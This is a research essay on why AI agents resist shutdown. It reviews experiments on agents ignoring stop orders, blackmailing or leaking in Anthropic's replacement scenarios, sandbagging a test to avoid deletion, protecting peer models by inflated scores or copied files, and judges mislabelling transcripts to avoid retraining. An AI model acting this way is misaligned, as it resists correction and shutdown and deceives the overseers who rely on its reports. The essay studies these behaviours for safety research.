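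These cases are still the most informative about motive, because doubt about the sender can no longer explain them. In one, Kimi K3 confirmed a scheduled shutdown, then asked to postpone it because it had finished the fix but not yet submitted it. If that was its real reason, the agent was protecting a result.

If agents carry on to protect their work, they might do so more often as it nears completion. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the recordings to 1.2% in the last, and agents mentioned being nearly finished more often. On Terminal-Bench, non-compliance peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end. Much of that fall came from Qwen, which called late requests suspicious less often. The timing alone is therefore weak evidence about whether agents carry on to protect their work.

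### When nobody will use the work

One of the six requests bears directly on outcome defence. It told the agent that the team had cancelled the task and would not merge its changes, meaning add them to the project. It then ordered the agent to stop, as the other requests did. This request produced the least non-compliance on all three task sets. The table again gives percentages:

| Request | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
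|---|---|---|---|
| The task is cancelled | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| A human overseer orders an emergency halt | 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| A plain request to stop | 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| A production emergency needs the resources | 0.7 | 6.1 | 2.4 |
| A scheduler orders a shutdown | 1.0 | 6.4 | 1.2 |
| The agent has used 95% of its token budget | 1.5 | 4.4 | 1.2 |

The low rate of refusing to stop after a cancellation fits agents that continue for the sake of the outcome. An agent that continues in order to get a fix into the project has no reason to do so once it learns that nobody will use the fix. If it mainly wanted to keep running, it would lose just as much by obeying the cancellation as by obeying the scheduler.

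The stated reasons are consistent with this. On Terminal-Bench, the published percentages imply that about 120 replies to the scheduler's order put the task first or called it nearly finished. Only 2 replies to the cancellation did so.

But agents gave either of those reasons in only about 6 replies to the human overseer's order, which did not mention what would happen to the work. Agents may put more weight on an emergency order from a person than on an automatic message from a scheduler. The requests also differ in how suspicious they look. Agents called the production emergency on Terminal-Bench suspicious in about 71% of their non-compliant replies to it, so its high rate of non-compliance is weak evidence of how much those agents valued their work.

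Some of the differences are also too small to trust. On SWE-bench, the 95% intervals for the cancellation and the plain request overlap almost completely. Without the signature check, the overseer's order had the lowest non-compliance on both benchmarks, at 0.9% and 3.1%, compared with 3.1% and 5.1% for the cancellation.

A better test would give every agent the same request, including the order to stop, except for one sentence. Half of the agents would read that the team still plans to merge their changes, and the other half that it will not. If the first group carries on more often, the prospect of a finished result probably keeps them going.

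Even then, as in SWE-Touch, the result would concern work that somebody had asked for, not a harmful side effect.

### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations and that some future ones probably will too. But he argues that existing evidence does not support the stronger claim that future systems will resist when their actions would lead to human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.

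In the earlier experiments that Thorstad discusses, some models acted to keep people or programs from shutting them down. He gives four reasons not to draw strong conclusions from the most comprehensive of these experiments: the task involved no significant harm; the experiment was one study of one task; the resistance came largely from one of the thirteen models, Grok 4; and clearer instructions removed the resistance in a follow-up with three leading models.

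*ShutdownMod* appeared a few months later and weakens two of these reasons. It covers 150 tasks and sessions from three sources, and the failures come from several developers' models. Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi all kept working at times in every task set, even with the signature check. Grok 4.6, a later version of the model Thorstad singles out, was among the most compliant. The other two reasons still hold. An agent that finished a bug fix would do no serious harm, and most models complied more often when they could confirm the sender.

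Thorstad also objects to some of the theory behind these worries. Elliott Thornley, who later worked on *ShutdownMod*, proved that under certain assumptions an agent will prevent its shutdown whenever it prefers what would happen if it stayed on. Thorstad replies that a request can change that preference. His dog would rather eat something foul than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent urgently ordered to stop learns that people expect harm if it continues, and it may also care about their wishes.

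People inform the agent in the same way when they announce a repair, so if the agent understands the message and deletes the archive again, the second deletion is stronger evidence about the agent than the first.

Thorstad also worries about the downsides of the precautions. One proposed method trains agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs, which gives them less reason to avoid shutdown. In a simple game where agents can extend their time to collect more coins, those trained this way often pass up the extra coins. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how common and how dangerous shutdown resistance is.

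### Small rates and abler agents

One reply is that even a small rate of resistance matters when people use agents on a large scale. If a company's agents receive 100,000 stop orders a day and carry on after 0.3% of them, there are 300 failures a day. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 independent orders is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

A test with no failures doesn't rule out such rates. Fable 5 had no non-compliant replies in 3,000 tests on Terminal-Bench with the signature check. That result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.1% even if the tests were independent, and they came from only 50 tasks. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses evaluation results to predict misaligned actions that appear only once a model is in wide use. Some of its questions concern changes that would temporarily shut the model down, but they are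 multiple-choice, and a model's answers may not match what it would do as an agent.

The argument from scale is a good reason to want a stop that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Munirathinam tested a program that ends the run as soon as a halt order appears, and it stopped all 120 runs across six models. The argument is a weaker answer to Thorstad, because 300 agents that each finish a harmless task don't together cause a catastrophe. It would be stronger if agents also resisted stopping when continuing did serious damage, but *ShutdownMod* didn't test that.

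A different reply concerns more capable agents. A commenter on *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, the Google DeepMind post that reported the follow-up with clearer instructions, argues that an obedient model may still have worked out that staying on would help with its task, but give more weight to the instruction for now. The commenter expects that reasoning to grow stronger as developers train models on longer tasks, and doubts that anyone can list every unwanted shortcut in a prompt. Another participant is more hopeful, arguing that if people can set an agent's limits in plain language and the agent puts those limits first, better models should make this easier.

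So far, more capable models don't generally seem to be more resistant. With the signature check, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3% on any of the three task sets, while the much smaller Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate on two of them. Biyani and colleagues also sent the plain request to 19 models on SWE-bench without the check. The small Qwen 3.5 9B failed to comply in 78% of cases and Opus 5 in none, but Sonnet 5, a far stronger model than the Qwen, failed in 44%.

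These figures don't establish how later agents will behave. The models were pursuing goals the task had given them, and an agent with a harmful goal left over from training might resist more strongly. The tests also began only after the request to stop had arrived, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would have received a perfect score.

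## Is the agent defending the outcome or defending itself?

An agent may resist shutdown because it wants to keep running or because it wants to finish its work. Experimenters can tell these motives apart by threatening the agent and the outcome separately. Experiments close to this design have found signs of both motives, and the balance varies widely between models and with the wording of the prompt. None of them involves a harmful side effect that people have undone.

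### Four conditions

Suppose the nightly-report agent can read and edit the company's schedule of automatic jobs. The experimenter adds one job to the schedule and sees whether the agent cancels it. The table lists four basic conditions and, in the last row, a variant in which another agent takes over the work.

| Threat | The job on the schedule | An agent that defends the reports | An agent that defends itself |
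|---|---|---|---|
| None | restarts the agent after the last report | leaves it | leaves it |
| To the outcome only | deletes the finished reports | cancels it | leaves it |
| To the agent only | deletes the agent after the last report | leaves it | cancels it |
| To both | deletes the agent halfway through the reports | cancels it | cancels it |
| To the agent only, with a handover | deletes the agent halfway, and another agent finishes the reports | leaves it | cancels it |

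The handover is the best comparison for the threat to both the agent and the outcome, because the two cases differ only in who finishes the reports. Waiting until the last report also changes how long the agent has been working and whether it has any work left.

A simple formula shows why the threat to both can't separate the motives. Let v be how much the agent values the outcome and s how much it values staying on for its own sake. Let p be the chance of the outcome if the agent stays on, q the chance if it doesn't, and c the cost of resisting, which includes any reluctance to disobey. The agent resists if

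v(p − q) + s > c

In an invented example, p is 0.9, q is 0.1 and c is 5. An agent with v = 10 and s = 0 values only the reports. Its total is 10 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 8, which is more than c, so it resists deletion. An agent with v = 0 and s = 8 values only itself, and it also resists because its total is 8. If another agent is just as likely to finish the reports, q rises to 0.9. The first agent's total then drops to zero and it allows the deletion, while the second agent still resists because its total is still 8.

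The agent that values only the reports was protecting itself as a means to an end, like Ward and colleagues' robot, which resists being switched off until the coffee arrives. This incentive is very general. A mathematical result from 2021 shows that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown when it rules out everything else.

An agent can also have both motives, with neither strong enough on its own to make it resist. If v is 4 and s is 3, the agent resists a deletion halfway through the reports, because 3.2 + 3 is more than 5. It accepts deletion once the reports are safe.

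### Shutdown after the work is done

In their 2025 follow-up, Google DeepMind researchers compared shutdown during a task with shutdown after it. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to fetch a series of easy maths problems and submit the answers. The third problem came with a warning that requesting the next one would shut the machine down, so the model couldn't both comply and finish. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times and counted a run as compliant only if the model requested the next problem immediately.

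| Version | Complied |
|---|---|
| Shutdown during the task | 7% |
| The same, with an earlier instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| The same, with shutdown given clear priority over the task | 100% |
| The same clear priority, and the shutdown will wipe and replace the model | 100% |
| Original instructions, with shutdown after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each. The 7% overstates Gemini's defiance, because trying to submit answers early also counted as non-compliance.

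In the last version, shutdown threatens only the agent, so a model with a strong tendency to preserve itself should have resisted there too. But this was an ordinary shutdown, which might have been temporary. The researchers tested the permanent wipe only with the clear instruction to put shutdown first, so they didn't test whether a model that had finished its work and had no such instruction would resist being wiped.

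In 33% of the non-compliant runs without an earlier instruction, Gemini's reasoning also mentioned that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge. The figure was 89% among the smaller number of non-compliant runs with the instruction. The researchers concluded that unclear instructions explained the resistance, and that this setup could neither establish nor rule out a mild preference for staying on.

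### Narrow and general self-preservation

In the discussion that followed, one of the researchers distinguished narrow from general self-preservation. An agent with the narrow kind avoids shutdown because that would interrupt its current task. The general kind would be a tendency, left over from training, to avoid shutdown whatever the task. The researcher thought the narrow kind was enough to explain the results, and found it much less worrying because people can tell an agent which instructions take priority.

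A critic replied that the distinction matters little for the risk. An agent can reach most goals more easily if it is still running, so it could work out in each session that it should avoid shutdown. It would then behave as if it had a lasting wish to survive, even with s at zero. The researcher answered that this depends on whether people control the agent's goals and limits in each session.

Palisade Research, which ran the original experiment, agreed that its models had mostly been trying to finish the task, but disagreed about how well clear instructions work. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises Palisade's later paper, in which stronger instructions to allow shutdown reduced sabotage in most models but didn't eliminate it. Models that already sabotaged shutdown did so modestly more often when told they would never run again. This is some evidence that they preferred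 to stay on, since the task was equally at risk either way.

More runs of the maths experiment can't settle this dispute, because both sides expect agents to resist when shutdown interrupts a task. A test that shut the agent down permanently but handed over its task would tell us more. An agent that still resisted would need some reason beyond the task it had been given.

### Replacement and goal conflict

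In a 2025 study, Anthropic separately varied the threat to the agent and the threat to its goal. Sixteen models each played an email agent at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive was about to replace the agent and was having an affair, which gave the agent a way to blackmail him.

In the version with a goal conflict, the agent had instructions to serve American interests, but the company was adopting a more global outlook, and the replacement shared the company's new goals. In the version without a conflict, the agent had no assigned goal, and the emails described the replacement as a better performer with the same priorities.

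To test a goal conflict alone, Anthropic used a different harmful act, leaking confidential blueprints. In this scenario, the agent's company guaranteed that it would not shut down or restrict the agent, and a supposed competitor that shared the agent's goal asked for the blueprints. Leaking them would not increase the agent's influence in the company. The table gives the percentage of 100 runs in which the agent did the harmful act, for seven of the models and on average.

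| Model | Blackmail, with conflict and replacement | Blackmail, with replacement by a model with the same goals | Leak, with conflict and no replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 78 | 100 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80 | 51 | 37 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 | 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79 | 25 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 | 4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9 | 0 | 76 |
| Average of all 16 models | 62 | 33 | 60 |

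With neither a conflict nor a replacement, no model blackmailed anyone, and one model leaked the documents once in 100 runs.

Removing the goal conflict roughly halved the average rate of blackmail, but the effect differed greatly between models. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 had looked fairly similar under the combined threat. Without the goal conflict, GPT-4.1's rate fell from 80% to zero, as we would expect if it was trying to stay on only to serve its assigned goal, while Claude Opus 4's rate hardly changed.

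The leak rates are harder to compare with the blackmail rates, because a model may be more willing to do one than the other. Claude Opus 4 leaked 96% of the time when it faced both the conflict and the replacement threat, and 57% of the time with the conflict alone, so the replacement threat seems to have increased leaking. But the replacement would have worked against the agent's goal, so the agent could still have been defending the outcome.

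Replacement by a model with the same goals is close to the handover condition, yet many models still blackmailed the executive. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical. Others reasoned that because they had served the company well, shutting them down must be bad for it. Others doubted the description of the new model, and one objected that the new model's priorities "cannot be verified". An agent with that doubt believes q is low, whatever the experimenter intended, so it may still be defending the outcome. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes. A future experiment could reduce the doubt by letting the agent watch its replacement do the job.

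### The wording of the prompts

Anthropic prompted the agent to consider what its situation implied for "your ability to continue pursuing your goals". Critics objected that this wording practically invites a model to think about its own survival. One critic rewrote the scenario so that a company was switching a product feature from Claude Opus 4 to an OpenAI model, and made the staff more professional. With the disputed wording still in the prompt, Claude accepted the change in only about half of 30 runs. It blackmailed the executive once, but often told other employees about the executive's affair.

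The critic then removed the wording from one version of the rewritten scenario and ran it ten times. Claude showed no concern for its own survival in any run and seemed to be trying to make the change succeed. The contrast is striking, although zero in ten is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%.

Removing the same wording from Anthropic's original scenario didn't stop the blackmail. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, Zvi quotes a similar reply from Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers, that "the behavior persists" without the disputed line. The wording may still have a large effect in a milder scenario. The original leaves the agent few options besides blackmail, because Anthropic's researchers deliberately implied that honest persuasion would fail and that nobody else could step in.

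Later models appear to behave better on this evaluation. Lynch and colleagues write that Anthropic has reported "substantial progress" in reducing the misbehaviour. Some of the improvement may come from models recognising the test, whose code Anthropic has published. *From 8B to Frontier* (2026), which extends the scenario to newer models, remarks in its discussion that the latest Claude and GPT models seem very good at detecting evaluations.

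An agent's behavior could depend heavily on whether it recognizes that it is being tested. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, the model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was in an evaluation.

### When somebody else can do the work

*SurvAIval* comes closer to testing both motives within the same scenarios. It tested fifteen models. In each scenario, a simulated person gives an agent a decision that affects the agent itself. For example, a hospital pharmacy agent discovers that its own dose checks are faulty and should report them, even though it will be switched off as a result. A judge model rated each agent's behaviour, and a program checked the tool log for the necessary step.

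Zhang and colleagues call it self-preservation whenever an agent prevents, delays or reverses its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, whatever the reason. I​n the table, "resistance" refers to the same behaviour, which leaves the motive open. The original version of each scenario threatens the agent with permanent deletion and gives the fallback only about a 30% chance of covering its work. Other versions change one feature at a time. The figures are percentages of all runs:

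| Version | Resistance | Resistance that blocked the necessary step | Resistance citing the agent's own fate | Resistance citing the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, and the work will probably fail | 30 | 24 | 10 | 12 |
| Restriction instead of deletion | 21 | 12 | 3 | 12 |
| Deletion, but the work is covered | 22 | 16 | 10 | 6 |

Covering the work is much like a handover. It halved the cases in which agents cited the task and left those citing their own fate unchanged. Replacing deletion with restriction had the opposite effect, reducing the cases in which agents cited their own fate but not those citing the task. In the formula, covering the work raises q, while a milder fate for the agent lowers s. The two changes reduced resistance by about the same amount, so both motives seem to have contributed to resistance across these models. No version combined the two changes, so it is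 unclear how much resistance would remain with both.

An agent's stated reason may differ from its real one. gpt-oss-120b resisted in 79 runs. In 35 of them, the reasoning it wrote before acting was mainly about its own survival, but it told the person so in only 17 of those.

The averages also combine models that responded very differently. Replacing deletion with restriction cut blocking resistance by 39 percentage points for Claude Haiku 5.5, while Gemini 3.1 Pro barely responded to any of the changes. Claude Haiku 5.5 often resisted by handing the decision back to the person. Zhang and colleagues count this as delay because the person had delegated the decision, but they accept that it can be reasonable.

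They also compared pairs of scenarios in which the agent makes the same decision but the cost falls on someone or something else:

- In a short knowledge test, agents deliberately gave wrong answers in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to their deletion, and in 5% when the score had no consequences.
- A coding agent had to uninstall itself and delete its memory. It resisted in 10% of runs, but in 54% when the memory held a free clinic's only copy of some notes.
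- In a cost cut, agents resisted the removal of an ordinary tool in 64% of runs and their own removal in 51%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The knowledge test is good evidence that some agents respond to their own fate, because no unfinished job depends on the score. With the clinic's notes, however, somebody who didn't know what was in the memory could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the agent was saving itself. Keeping the notes still counted as resistance, because the agent only had to tell the person about them.

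### Agents without special encouragement

Many of these scenarios push agents towards misbehaviour. In March 2026, Mia Hopman and colleagues reported how often agents scheme, meaning that they covertly pursue goals of their own, when nothing in the prompt encourages it. They built four realistic settings in which scheming could help an agent preserve itself, gain resources or protect its goals. In one type of task, the agent writes the analysis that the company will use to decide whether to keep the agent.

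According to Elstner, who worked on the study, scheming was close to zero at baseline, except in one setting where Gemini 3 Pro Preview reached 3%. Prompt passages that the researchers designed to encourage agency and goal-directedness could produce high rates of scheming, but passages from the prompts of real agent products rarely did.

The induced scheming was also fragile. Removing a single tool could reduce its rate from 59% to 7%, and more oversight sometimes increased it by up to 25 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues note that, for one model and prompt, removing the threat of deletion nearly eliminated the scheming. That result suggests self-preservation, but only in a model whose prompt had already encouraged it to act on its own goals.

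Prompts that supply a goal can have a similar effect. In *SchemeArena* (2026), adding an explicit long-term goal raised scheming rates to 74–81% in four older models. By contrast, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that a notice of permanent termination had no clear effect on how often agents took forbidden shortcuts. A threat to the agent may matter little unless something else in the situation inclines it to act on the threat.

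Low baseline rates are reassuring, but they make the four conditions hard to compare. If an agent resists in 3% of runs under one threat and 1% under another, an experiment needs roughly 770 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Stronger prompts make the difference easier to detect, but they may create the motive the experiment is supposed to find.

### Protecting another model

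A model that saves another model from shutdown isn't saving itself, and it may have no task that depends on the other's survival. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in jobs where following instructions would lead to the shutdown of a peer, another model they had dealt with before. In one job, the model scores the peer's answers, and the company will switch the peer off if the score is low. In another, the model is allowed to move only recent files off a server that is about to close, and the file containing the peer is too old to qualify.

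All eight models sometimes protected the peer, for example by inflating its score, disabling the shutdown setting or copying its file to another server. They also protected uncooperative peers, though less often than peers that had been cooperative.

The press article *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's file in up to 97%. The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 99%, which agrees with the first figure. These are the highest rates for particular models and situations, so they are weak evidence of how often a typical model protects a peer.

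An independent replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs* (2026), confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios but not its size. Its rates were within 10 percentage points of the published ones for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but differed by more than 20 for Gemini 3 Flash, the model behind the 99.7% figure. The original researchers also got results different from their published ones when they re-ran Gemini 3 Flash with the same setup. Google may have changed the model in the meantime.

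The replication also replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models tested this way protected the person about as much as they had protected the AI. This makes loyalty among AI systems an unlikely explanation and suggests the models were reluctant to cause serious harm to anyone they had worked with.

Protecting a peer counts as defending an outcome, but nobody had asked the model to produce that outcome. An experimenter who looks only at the assigned task could therefore miss what the agent is defending.

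A peer can also give a model a reason to protect itself. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in an average of 31% of trials when a peer was present and 1% when none was. The abstract confirms that self-preservation was stronger with a peer but gives no rates. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that the peer would "lose its partner" without Flash. If that was its real reason, Flash was staying on for the peer's sake.

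### Labels that protect refusals

Lynch and colleagues found another case that is hard to classify. They gave judge models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. Some instructions concerned experiments meant to distress AI models, and others concerned surveillance of citizens. Each judge had to say whether Claude had followed the instruction. The correct label was always "non-compliant."

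The researchers varied one sentence about how the company would use the labels. In the standard version, the company would train future models to avoid behaviour labelled non-compliant, so a truthful label would discourage such refusals. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the false label in 74.4% of 90 calls. In the reversed version, the company would train models to avoid behaviour labelled compliant, so the false label would discourage the refusals. The rate fell to 3.3%. The transcripts and the correct label were the same in both versions, so confusion about the transcripts can't explain the difference.

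A stricter definition of "non-compliant" helped a lot, and Opus 4.8 then labelled 92.2% of the transcripts correctly. Letting it decline to label helped less. With that option and the looser definition, it still gave the false label in 16.7% of calls. Judges from other companies gave false labels in at most 14.4% of calls in the standard version. But all the transcripts showed a Claude model acting on values that Claude models tend to share, so other judges might behave similarly on transcripts that involve different values.

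Nobody threatened to shut down these judges, but self-preservation also includes acting to avoid being modified, and the labels would supposedly train later models from the judge's own company. In some runs, Opus 4.8 described the truthful label as "training future versions of me". Other reasoning contained a more general objection to teaching an AI not to refuse harmful requests. So the same false label could protect either the judge's own values or an outcome in the world, much like Gemini's secret sabotage of an experiment that would have altered another model.

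Telling the judge that the labels will train an unrelated company's model could separate these motives. Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison with transcripts for training a lie detector. Agents labelled deceptive transcripts as honest in 21% of runs when the detector would monitor the agent itself, and in 7% when it would monitor another agent or a human employee. Whether the agent itself would be monitored clearly mattered, but some mislabelling remained when it would not be.

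### The missing tests of harmful side effects

These experiments concern assigned goals, unfinished work, other models or values. Like *ShutdownMod*, they don't show what an agent would do about a harmful side effect that its task no longer needs. In the archive example, the conditions would be as follows:

| Threat | What the operator does after the agent deletes the archive | Closest experiment so far |
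|---|---|---|
| None | leaves the archive deleted and the agent running | control runs without a threat or goal conflict |
| To the outcome only | recovers the archive and leaves the agent running | leaks to serve an assigned goal |
| To the agent only | schedules the agent's deletion after the last report and leaves the archive deleted | shutdown after the maths problems |
| To both | schedules the agent's deletion after the last report and plans to recover the archive afterwards | blackmail under a goal conflict and replacement |

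None of the four conditions has results yet for side effects of this kind. The most important missing result is for the condition that threatens only the outcome, which is the reversal test.

A handover would need two versions, because the next agent might finish the reports without keeping the archive deleted. In one version, the operator says the next agent will finish the reports and the archive will stay deleted. In the other, the operator says the next agent will finish the reports and then recover the archive.

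An agent whose only goal is to finish reports should accept both handovers, while one whose goal is to keep running should resist both. An agent whose goal is to keep the archive lost should resist only when its successor would recover the data. It might do so by wiping the backup before it shuts down rather than by preventing its own deletion, so the experimenter should check the backup even if the agent doesn't try to prevent its shutdown.
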